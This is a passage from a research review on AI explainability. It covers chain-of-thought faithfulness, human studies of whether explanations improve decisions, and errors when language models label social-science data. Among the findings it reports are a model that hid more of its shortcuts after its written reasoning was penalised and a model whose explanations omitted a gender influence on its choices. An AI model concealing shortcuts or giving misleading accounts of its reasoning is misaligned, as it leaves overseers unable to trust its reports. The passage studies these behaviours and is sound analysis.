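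Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that such tests become less informative as models improve, because better models are misled by hints less often. But hints still work. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models on 498 questions, each with six kinds of hint, and the answer changed to match the hint in 10,276 of 35,856 hinted runs (about 29%). Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

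The results also depend on how researchers count an acknowledgement. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which tested commercial models on medical questions, used a program to search the explanations for references to the hint. Such a program could count an explanation as an acknowledgement even if it mentioned the hint only to deny using it. A missing acknowledgement proves only that the reasoning left out one cause, and the rest of the text may still describe steps that the model took.

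Another test deletes steps from the written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model seems not to have relied on those steps. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared one such measure with people's judgements of whether the reasoning was faithful. The measure scored 0.35, where 0.5 is chance, so it tended to rate unfaithful reasoning above faithful reasoning. This is probably because a model that really solved a problem can work out a missing step again and still reach the same answer.

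Training can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Self-explanations that help predict behaviour

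Planted hints are good at catching failures but don't measure how much a typical explanation reveals. Mayne and colleagues instead tested whether a self-explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models short descriptions of cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in one or two details. They made these predictions with and without the explanation, for 7,000 pairs of cases.

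Explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. A gain of 9 points is more impressive if accuracy starts at 90% than if it starts at 50%, so the team also calculated

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the explanations have removed 9 of the 30 points of error, a normalised gain of 30%. The gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across the 18 models. It also varied by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

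This is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about how models behave, but even the best ones left almost two thirds of the prediction errors uncorrected. Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the gap. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% from its explanations.

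The gain also does not show that the models were reporting their own reasons. When the team replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the normalised gain was still 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. Most of the benefit therefore came from reading a sensible argument for the answer, whichever model wrote it. Only the remaining 1.7 to 4.3 points may reflect a model's knowledge of itself.

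Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed the explanation would have expected it to continue again, and would not have suspected that gender mattered.

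The experiment covered short yes-or-no questions, so the percentages may not apply to a long research report. The models also had no obvious incentive to hide anything, and a model that gains from concealing a shortcut may explain itself less faithfully.

### Self-reports and the wording around them

Models also describe their own state, using words such as "stuck" or "confident", and analysts may take this as a sign of how a task is going. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models a task that was impossible because a system rejected all the data they submitted. The models rated their strain from 1 to 7 with each action. Some runs included a tool that was described as clearing strain and restoring a neutral state but had no effect on the task.

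After the models used this tool, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although none of the study's 200 runs succeeded. A neutrally described tool had a smaller effect, and the soothing description lowered ratings even when the tool's reply was neutral. Telling the four models to ignore such wording did not remove the effect in two of them.

Szeider leaves open whether the ratings were false or accurately tracked some internal state that the wording had changed. Either way, they did not track progress. The ratings were reports of a state, not reasons for an answer, so the experiment is little evidence of whether a model's account of a loan decision is faithful. But it does give analysts good reason not to treat "I am now more confident" as evidence that the work has improved.

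### Judging self-explanations by their use

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that researchers should also judge self-explanations by whether they help people make decisions. They doubt that the usual tests suit language models. Adding or removing a comma can change a model's answer, so a different answer after an edit may have nothing to do with the reason being tested. A model may also fall back on general knowledge when the relevant words are missing. In some experiments, models still labeled a text as positive or negative after researchers removed every word that expressed a feeling.

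Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a self-explanation as an argument for people to evaluate. For example, a model might list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor, who can check each item against the patient's records.

They present usefulness as an addition to faithfulness, not a replacement for it, and accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That claim is too strong for the doctor, who acts on the records and not on the model's account of itself, but it is right for someone investigating discrimination. A lender's model could give a sound argument for refusing a loan without mentioning that the applicant's postcode had tipped the decision. Even if everything in the argument were true, the investigator would miss the postcode's influence.

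### What an analyst can infer from each method

Counterfactuals are the easiest explanations to trust because anyone who can run the model can confirm them. But a confirmed counterfactual is only a fact about the model. It does not show, for example, that new bank details are a sign of fraud.

A large LIME or SHAP value is a good reason to change that input and run the model again. A small value does not rule out that the model relies on the input, and the sign of a SHAP value does not show whether raising the input would raise or lower the output. If several inputs are closely correlated, the analyst should report them as a group. The analyst would need other models or an experiment to tell which of them matters in the world and not just in one model.

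A heat map can suggest where to look if the method has passed a scrambling test on similar pictures. The analyst can then cover the highlighted area and see whether the model's answer changes. Even if the map shows nothing suspicious, the training data may still contain the problem.

Written reasoning still provides leads, but its failure to mention a shortcut is weak evidence that the model did not use one, and even weaker if the developers penalised the model for discussing shortcuts. A self-explanation is best read as an argument for the answer, and the analyst can test it by changing a detail it does not mention. If the explanation does not mention gender but changing the gender reverses the answer, the explanation has left out something important.

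Researchers can test an explanation based on a model's internal features by suppressing one of those features, as in the preeclampsia example. A successful test supports the explanation for that one answer, and researchers would have to repeat the test before applying the same explanation to another patient.

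## Whether explanations help people understand and use an output

An explanation can accurately describe what a model did without helping the person who reads it. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving people the same outputs with and without them. These studies measure at least four outcomes, and a gain in one is easy to mistake for a gain in another.

An auditor who reads an explanation of why a system scored an invoice 0.82 may feel that the system makes sense. The auditor may also be able to predict how it will score the next invoice, notice when a score is wrong, or make better decisions about which suppliers to investigate. None of these guarantees the others; for example, an auditor who can predict every score may still not know which scores are wrong.

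### A readable model that people could predict but not correct

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. For some people the model used two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used eight. Some could also see the model's formula, while others saw only the price it predicted.

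In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who had the eight-input model without its formula. But they followed its predictions no more closely on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was too high. People who could see the model's formula corrected this error less than people who could not, even though the formula showed what caused it. The same thing happened in the second experiment, which used 750 new participants and prices closer to the US median.

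This probably happened because the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note saying that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected the error better in the experiment where they made their own estimates before seeing the model. The participants were members of the public, and a professional valuer might have noticed the odd layout without help.

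### Explanations that make people agree

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations of an opaque model on 1,626 people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Also showing them LIME's highlights of the words that had most influenced the AI made no significant difference (88%). Across the tasks, explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. More people found the highlights useful when an expert had chosen them than when LIME had (53%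 compared with 38%), but their accuracy did not significantly improve.

An explanation that only makes people agree with an AI more often can still improve their decisions if the AI is usually right. Suppose an auditor has to clear or query each of 100 invoices, and does the opposite of what the system advises whenever they reject its advice. Without explanations, the auditor accepts 70% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. With explanations, those figures rise to 90% and 70%.

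| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| System right on 80 invoices: good decisions | 68 | 78 |
| System right on 80 invoices: errors caught | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| System right on 50 invoices: good decisions | 65 | 60 |
| System right on 50 invoices: errors caught | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 |

With the better system, the auditor makes ten more good decisions but catches half as many errors. An auditor who accepted all the advice would do even better, making 80 good decisions. Bansal and colleagues found this pattern in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

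Some positive results may therefore reflect little more than people agreeing with the advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so an explanation that persuaded people to accept any advice would also have improved their accuracy.

### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) examined how bad AI advice affects diagnosis. The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Each participant was assigned two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half also saw image-based explanations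 of the predictions.

| | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | Not applicable |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The harm from the biased model was much larger than the benefit from the standard model, and explanations did not reliably prevent it. The estimated benefit of explaining the biased model was 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which is consistent with explanations undoing much of the harm or making it slightly worse.

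Clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating before it can help them, Sarah Jabbour said in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. An image that highlights part of a lung, for example, shows which area influenced the model's output but not why that area suggests pneumonia.

Specialists may also gain little from heat maps when the AI is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, not a significant improvement.

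### Intelligence staff who could choose their explanation

*The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, reports two experiments with people who do intelligence work. In one, imagery analysts counted the four-door cars in four blurry satellite images, with a suggested count from what they believed was an AI system. One group saw only the suggestion. The other saw a table of statistics for six models, each with its own count, and had learned to pick the model with the lowest values on two measures of fit. Hood called this second condition the high level of explainability.

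Hood recruited 75 analysts, of whom 47 finished. Those with the table had an average error of 3.94, compared with 6.06 for the others. But Hood had scattered the suggestions at random around the right answer rather than taking them from an AI system. The table did not describe how any real model counted cars, so the improvement cannot have come from understanding a model's reasoning.

In the other experiment, 124 current and former business analysts and editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency counted the mistakes in short texts. Half could choose between the plain suggestion and the detailed table, and Hood assigned one or the other to the rest. About 68% of those with a choice took the plain version. Whichever they chose, they were about as accurate as those assigned the table. Of those with a choice, 88.7% completed the task, compared with 45.2% of those without one.

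The completion result is more reliable than the accuracy comparison, because more than half of the people without a choice dropped out, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. Hood also reports the same two averages, 3.30 and 3.90, for people's errors and for how much they said they relied on the AI, so one pair is probably a mistake. Neither choice nor the table made people follow the suggestions more closely. Hood suggests they worked harder, although those with a choice did not spend more time on the task.

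### What the pooled studies show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Explaining the AI's output made no significant difference to either result, and neither did stating the AI's confidence.

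Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One research team used the same design for several tasks, and its AI was right 73% of the time on both bird photographs and fake hotel reviews. On the bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On the hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

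In September 2026, Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that explanations may help when participants are also told the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers included experiments with this feedback. Human–AI combinations did better than the better of person or AI alone when participants received both explanations and feedback (g = 0.30), but worse when they received explanations without feedback (g = −0.31).

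The positive figure comes from only 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about them could account for the difference. Even when people judging beer reviews learned the right answer after every review, explanations helped them no more than the AI's stated confidence alone. Many analysts get no such feedback, or get it years later.

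A newer analysis covers generative AI, such as language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, use AI agents to find papers, extract their results and update the pooled figures. By late October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. As in the earlier analysis, people with AI did better overall than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

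This time, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). That differs from the 2024 finding, but it does not show that explanations help people catch errors. As with the 100 invoices, an explanation that merely made people accept more advice would also improve their results whenever the AI was better than they were. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

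### Fluent explanations from language models

Language models usually give reasons without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how such reasons affect readers. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Some answers were right and others wrong, and they came with or without an explanation and clickable sources.

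Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People were less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. Both explanations and sources made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

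*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who could not easily check the answers. High school graduates, in five groups of 25, saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. In the table, the share of wrong answers accepted is derived from the other two figures.

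| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of that text | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Only the arguments on both sides clearly led people to accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones. Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning texts persuade people without informing them seems too harsh, since the full text raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by only about two. Each group made only about 200 judgements, though, so most of these differences could be due to chance. People rated the reasoning text and its summary least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, although these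 were the only explanations drawn from the model's own working.

### Sources and stated uncertainty

Sources can make a claim seem more reliable even if nobody opens them. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people rated the accuracy of a chatbot's statements about data. The average rating was 0.93 with no explanation, 2.44 with the code behind the statement and 2.55 with citations. People also understood the system better with citations than with code. But higher ratings are an improvement only if the statements are accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations raised trust even though they only weakly supported the claims.

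People seem to value evidence they can inspect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which all 208 online workers could open the documents the AI had used. In addition to the documents, some saw an argument for the AI's verdict or an explanation of why it was uncertain, while others saw only a number for its uncertainty. In every group, people overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source. Those who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who relied on it less tended to use the documents. The experiment does not show whether reading the documents made people more sceptical or whether sceptical people chose to read them.

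Stating uncertainty has had mixed results. *PaperTrail* (2026) reviews recent experiments. In some, expressions of uncertainty reduced overreliance, and highlights showing the model's confidence helped people catch errors. In another, marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer also reduced overreliance. But these methods often took people more time and did not reliably help them distinguish good advice from bad, and a warning that makes people doubt everything will also make them reject right answers.

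The form of the warning can also matter. In two further experiments with 260 online participants, Hood gave advice about fictional films either in words, such as "likely", or as a percentage. Participants whom Hood had made to feel they lacked expertise tended to accept more of the advice if its form had changed since the practice round.

### When an explanation is worth reading

An explanation is most likely to reveal an error when checking it takes less effort than redoing the task. Judging a beer review took people about 17 seconds, so reading highlighted words saved little time, and the highlights could draw attention away from a negative ending. By contrast, a planner reviewing a bus forecast can look up a cited population figure in a few minutes, while making a new forecast might take weeks. This is probably much of the reason sources help more than fluent arguments, although a source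 can expose errors only in the claims it is cited for.

Knowing the subject also helps. In the experiment with exam problems, reasoning texts and their summaries seemed most useful to people familiar with a problem, while arguments on both sides worked best for people who doubted they could solve it. In the experiment with book reviews, most of the AI's mistakes were obvious, and explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. But expertise helps only if the explanation contains something an expert can check. The clinicians knew their subject too, and the biased model still misled them.

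The evidence is less direct that people benefit more from being told what an output means than how the model produced it. A note that an apartment was unusual helped people more than the formula did, and fact-checkers preferred documents to the AI's arguments. In another experiment from the medical imaging review, with 118 non-experts, counterfactual images did better than LIME and one other method on measures of understanding, trust and satisfaction. None of these measures shows that the participants would have made better decisions. To separate the effect of meaning from the effect of simplicity, researchers would need to explain the same outputs in both ways, with the same detail and reading effort.

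### Whether users and developers need different things

The evidence partly supports Broniatowski's claim that users mainly need meaning and developers mainly need mechanism. These experiments give good evidence that showing users how a model works often fails to improve their decisions. They did not test developers on the same systems, so they cannot show that developers benefit more. With the classifier that relied on the word "Posting", seeing the mechanism helped someone find a fault before release. But Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when considering them for deployment.

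People also need different information at different times. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US report on military uses of AI, separates information about what a system is doing now from explanations of what it has done. According to the report, people under time pressure are likely to rely mainly on the current information, because they cannot absorb a long explanation mid-task. Explanations would help them understand the system better before the next task. An operator who needs only a clear warning during an incident may therefore need much more technical detail at the review afterwards.

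People in similar jobs can also prefer different explanations. About a third of the intelligence staff who had a choice in Hood's experiment preferred the detailed table. Giving everyone in that role the same explanation would have suited only some of them.

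## How often conclusions drawn with opaque models are wrong, and what corrects them

If a language model mislabels a few of two hundred staff interviews, the analyst's report may still be right. The mistakes matter when they change a conclusion, such as that night staff distrust management more than day staff do. In 2025, Joachim Baumann and colleagues measured how often this happens in the social sciences, where researchers increasingly use language models instead of people to label texts.

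### Replacing human labels with a model's

Baumann and colleagues took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies. In one task, people had decided whether sentences in British party manifestos were economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen language models relabelled the texts, with at least five prompts per task, and produced 13 million labels.

The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One might be that Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and with each model's labels, and treated the human-label result as correct. The table compares GPT-4o, which did best overall, with one of the smallest models.

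| Error | What the model's labels show | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | A difference where the human labels show none | 26% | 26% |
| Missed effect | No difference where the human labels show one | 32% | 59% |
| Reversed effect | A difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Wrong size | A real difference, but too large or too small (average error) | 41% | 77% |

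Overall, the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. These figures leave out errors in the estimated size of a difference, and give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. For GPT-4o, the error rate was 26% where there was no difference and 36% where there was one, which averages to 31%. Labels assigned at random led to wrong conclusions 53% of the time, so the smallest models were hardly better than guessing.

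Some of these errors occur because a result that is just statistically significant with one set of labels may fall just short with another. When the human labels gave a borderline result, false positives approached 70%. But errors were also common when the result was far from the significance threshold. The human labels may contain mistakes too. The team removed texts on which annotators disagreed, but many tasks had only one human label per text.

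The errors were hard to predict. In a statistical analysis, the task, model, prompt and result together explained only 15% of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong. Most of that explained variation came from whether there was a significant difference to find. The task accounted for 21% of the explained variation, label accuracy for 8%, and prompt style for about 0.1%.

The last figure understates the importance of prompts because it leaves out any effect a prompt has by making the labels more accurate. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that reordering a prompt's clauses without changing its intended meaning moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the share of texts that one model classified as opposing abortion ranged from 37.1% to 53.9% depending on the prompt, while the correct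 share was 67.5%.

This sensitivity makes it easy to produce a chosen result. For 94% of hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Some combination also hid the difference for 98% of hypotheses where it was real, and reversed it for 68%. Even with only the seven best models, a researcher could have found a false difference in about 70% of cases.

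### Why accurate labels can still give a wrong answer

In the study by Baumann and colleagues, one task had an F1 score of 0.93 and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. This can happen when a model's mistakes fall mostly on one of the groups a researcher wants to compare.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated study of a new antibiotic. Three imaginary models read 10,000 patients' notes and label whether each patient had a bad reaction. The drug's true effect on the risk of a reaction is 1.0 on the scale that logistic regression uses.

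| Accuracy of the labels | Where the mistakes fall | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 85.0% | At random | 0.62 |
| 93.6% | Mostly missed reactions among patients on the new drug | 0.37 |
| 93.8% | Mostly missed reactions among the other patients | 1.43 |

The least accurate of the three models gives the closest estimate of the drug's risk. The other two greatly understate or overstate that risk, although a buyer who compared the models' accuracy would think them interchangeable.

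Yang and Wang also reanalysed a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils in American primary schools. The estimated effect was 0.44 using human graders' essay scores. When eight language models graded the essays instead, every model's scores showed a benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not produce the estimate closest to 0.44. In a second study, on how Russian state television assigns credit and blame for economic news, changing the model sometimes reversed the conclusion.

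None of this shows that opacity caused the errors. A readable word list may also mislabel texts, and Baumann and colleagues did not compare language models with readable models. But opacity makes the errors harder to anticipate, because a researcher cannot read the model's rule to see which group it will treat badly.

### Whether newer models do better

Baumann and colleagues tested models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o families, all released in 2024 or 2025. They limited each answer to 20 tokens (words or parts of words), which left the models no room to reason first. Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment with models from 2026, so the 31% may be too high for current ones.

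The closest recent study is encouraging about the labels themselves. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and gave the same texts and instructions to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On the seven tasks where people agreed most with each other, their average was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven, people averaged only 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

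The models also tended to disagree about the same texts that people disagreed about. When the researchers rewrote one vague set of instructions, agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between a model's label and a human's is often a sign of an unclear text or instruction rather than a mistake by the model.

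This is a fair objection to treating human labels as the truth, but it explains less of the earlier result, because Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which annotators disagreed. They also found no significant link between how much people agreed on a task and how often the conclusions were wrong. Nakamura and colleagues compared labels, not the conclusions of the 14 studies, so their models could still make mistakes that favour one group. The three people also had no training or practice on the tasks, and a trained team would probably have agreed more.

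Current models can also make errors that fact-checking would not reveal. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) asked three commercial models to label people's occupation, age and country using only a short text. Some texts did not contain this information, so the right answer was "cannot determine". Given a sentence about Sheryl Crow's love of long walks and vegetable garden, GPT-5.6 Luna labelled her occupation as entertainment, which is true but cannot be determined from the sentence.

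When a text used a famous name, Luna filled in a missing occupation 17.0% of the time, a missing age 14.9% and a missing country 6.8%. It never did so with invented names. Of its 359 unsupported labels, 354 were true of the famous person, but a researcher studying what the texts reveal about people would be measuring the model's memory instead. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did not fill in missing details this way, and all three models followed the text when it contradicted what they had learned in training.

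Warning Luna that it would lose the work if its accuracy was low raised the rate of unsupported occupations to 25.7%. Hiding the names reduced the rate to zero, as did reminding Luna that the person might only share a name with someone famous. However, the reminder also made Luna less accurate about gender when the text stated it.

### Error bars that ignore the choice of model

Researchers usually report a margin of error that reflects how many texts they sampled. Suppose a model marks 30% of 10,000 customer emails as complaints about late delivery. The usual formula gives a margin of 0.9 percentage points. But if the results from other reasonable models and prompts would vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the true margin is about 6 points. Sampling 100,000 emails would shrink the reported margin to 0.3 points but leave the true one at nearly 6.

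*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured this problem in systems where language models label texts or judge other models' answers. In two applications, on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Messing also ran a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. With 2,000 comparisons, intervals that should have contained the right value 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time. They contained it more often with 100 comparisons, because having less data left a wider interval around the one judge's opinion.

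The remedy is to run a small pilot with several models and prompts, work out which choice moves the results most, and average over it. For a sum of independent sources of error, the variance of the result is roughly

variance between texts / number of texts + variance between prompts / number of prompts + variance between models / number of models

Messing's full formula also includes interactions, such as two models disagreeing about particular texts. On the safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every combination reduced the error by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

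In the email example, averaging three models would reduce the true margin of error from about 6 points to 3.5. But if all three count polite questions about delivery dates as complaints, the average will contain the same mistake. Messing's method measures how consistent the results are, but provides little evidence about whether they are correct.

### Correcting an estimate with hand labels

A random sample of hand-labelled emails can correct a mistake that every model shares. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method, which for a simple share works like this:

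corrected share = model's share in the large sample − (model's share − people's share in the hand-labelled sample)

Suppose the 10,000 emails come from a much larger stream, and people label a separate random sample of 500 from the same stream. They find complaints about late delivery in 120, or 24%. The model misses 10 of these complaints and wrongly marks 40 other emails, so it marks 150 in total, or 30%. It overstates the share by 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 30% − 6% = 24%.

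To find the margin of error, count each wrongly marked email as +1, each missed complaint as −1 and each correct label as 0. The variance of these errors is 50/500 − (30/500)² = 0.0964. The variance of the model's labels is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 95% margin is then

1.96 × √(0.0964/500 + 0.21/10,000) = 0.029

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 30% | 0.9 points |
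| 500 hand labels alone | 24% | 3.7 points |
| Model's labels, corrected | 24% | 2.9 points |

The uncorrected estimate looks the most precise, but it is wrong. The model still helps, because without it people would have to label about 850 emails to reach a margin of error of 2.9 points.

The method works for any model, however opaque, because it doesn't require anyone to know why the model made its 50 mistakes. But the people's labels have to be right, and the hand-labelled emails have to be drawn at random from the same stream. Five hundred emails from last year would not correct for a mistake the model makes only on this year's emails.

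A poor model can make the corrected estimate less precise than hand labels alone. If the model had wrongly marked 100 emails and missed 70, it would still have marked 30%, but the margin after correction would be 5.2 points. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) introduces a version of the correction that gives less weight to the model's labels when they are inaccurate, so the result is never less precise than with hand labels alone.

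The method is less helpful for comparing groups. Suppose half the emails come from new customers and half from old ones, and the model makes mistakes at the same rates in both. The corrected difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 5.7 points, because each group has only 250 hand labels. If new customers really complain 5 points more often, the company would miss the difference more often than not.

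Baumann and colleagues found that corrections had the same drawback in practice. When they mixed hand labels with uncorrected model labels, the false positive rate was 30% to 38%. One correction method reduced it to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 hand labels. But corrections raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing the labels uncorrected. With 1,000 hand labels, the most reliable approach on average was to use only those labels, which still led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time.

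A researcher announcing a discovery should therefore correct the labels or use hand labels alone. Someone who is only looking for leads may reasonably prefer the uncorrected labels, since missing a problem could do more harm than following a false lead.

### A shortcut in chest X-rays

A test can miss a model's fault even when the right answers are known. In 2020 many research teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar models and examined how they reached their predictions in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*.

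The 408 training images of patients with COVID-19 came mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while more than 112,000 images of other patients came from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering, would therefore predict the diagnosis. The models did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

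That test showed something was wrong but didn't identify the cause. The team then made heat maps, which often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. Another neural network altered X-rays of patients without COVID-19 to resemble those of patients with it. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often changed the letters too.

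The researchers then checked whether the letters mattered by swapping them between two X-rays. The model's odds of COVID-19 for the healthy patient's image rose about a million-fold, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the odds.

The team tried two simpler models, a smaller neural network and a logistic regression on features from a larger one, but both lost as much performance on outside images. The logistic regression was not readable, because its inputs came from an opaque network, so the experiment is little evidence for or against Rudin's proposal. It does show that a smaller model can still learn from misleading data.

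Tests on outside data also cannot find every shortcut. The models could tell a patient's sex from an X-ray, at new hospitals as well as old ones. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a model could use sex as a clue and still pass the outside test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

Better data is the lasting remedy for shortcuts, and researchers can also look for them before anyone relies on a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that test whether an irrelevant image property, such as sharpness or contrast, separates patients with COVID-19 from the rest. These tests found such shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely used public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. According to *A Pipeline for Automated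 Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, shortcuts were a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found so few models fit for clinical use.

### Which errors each check can find

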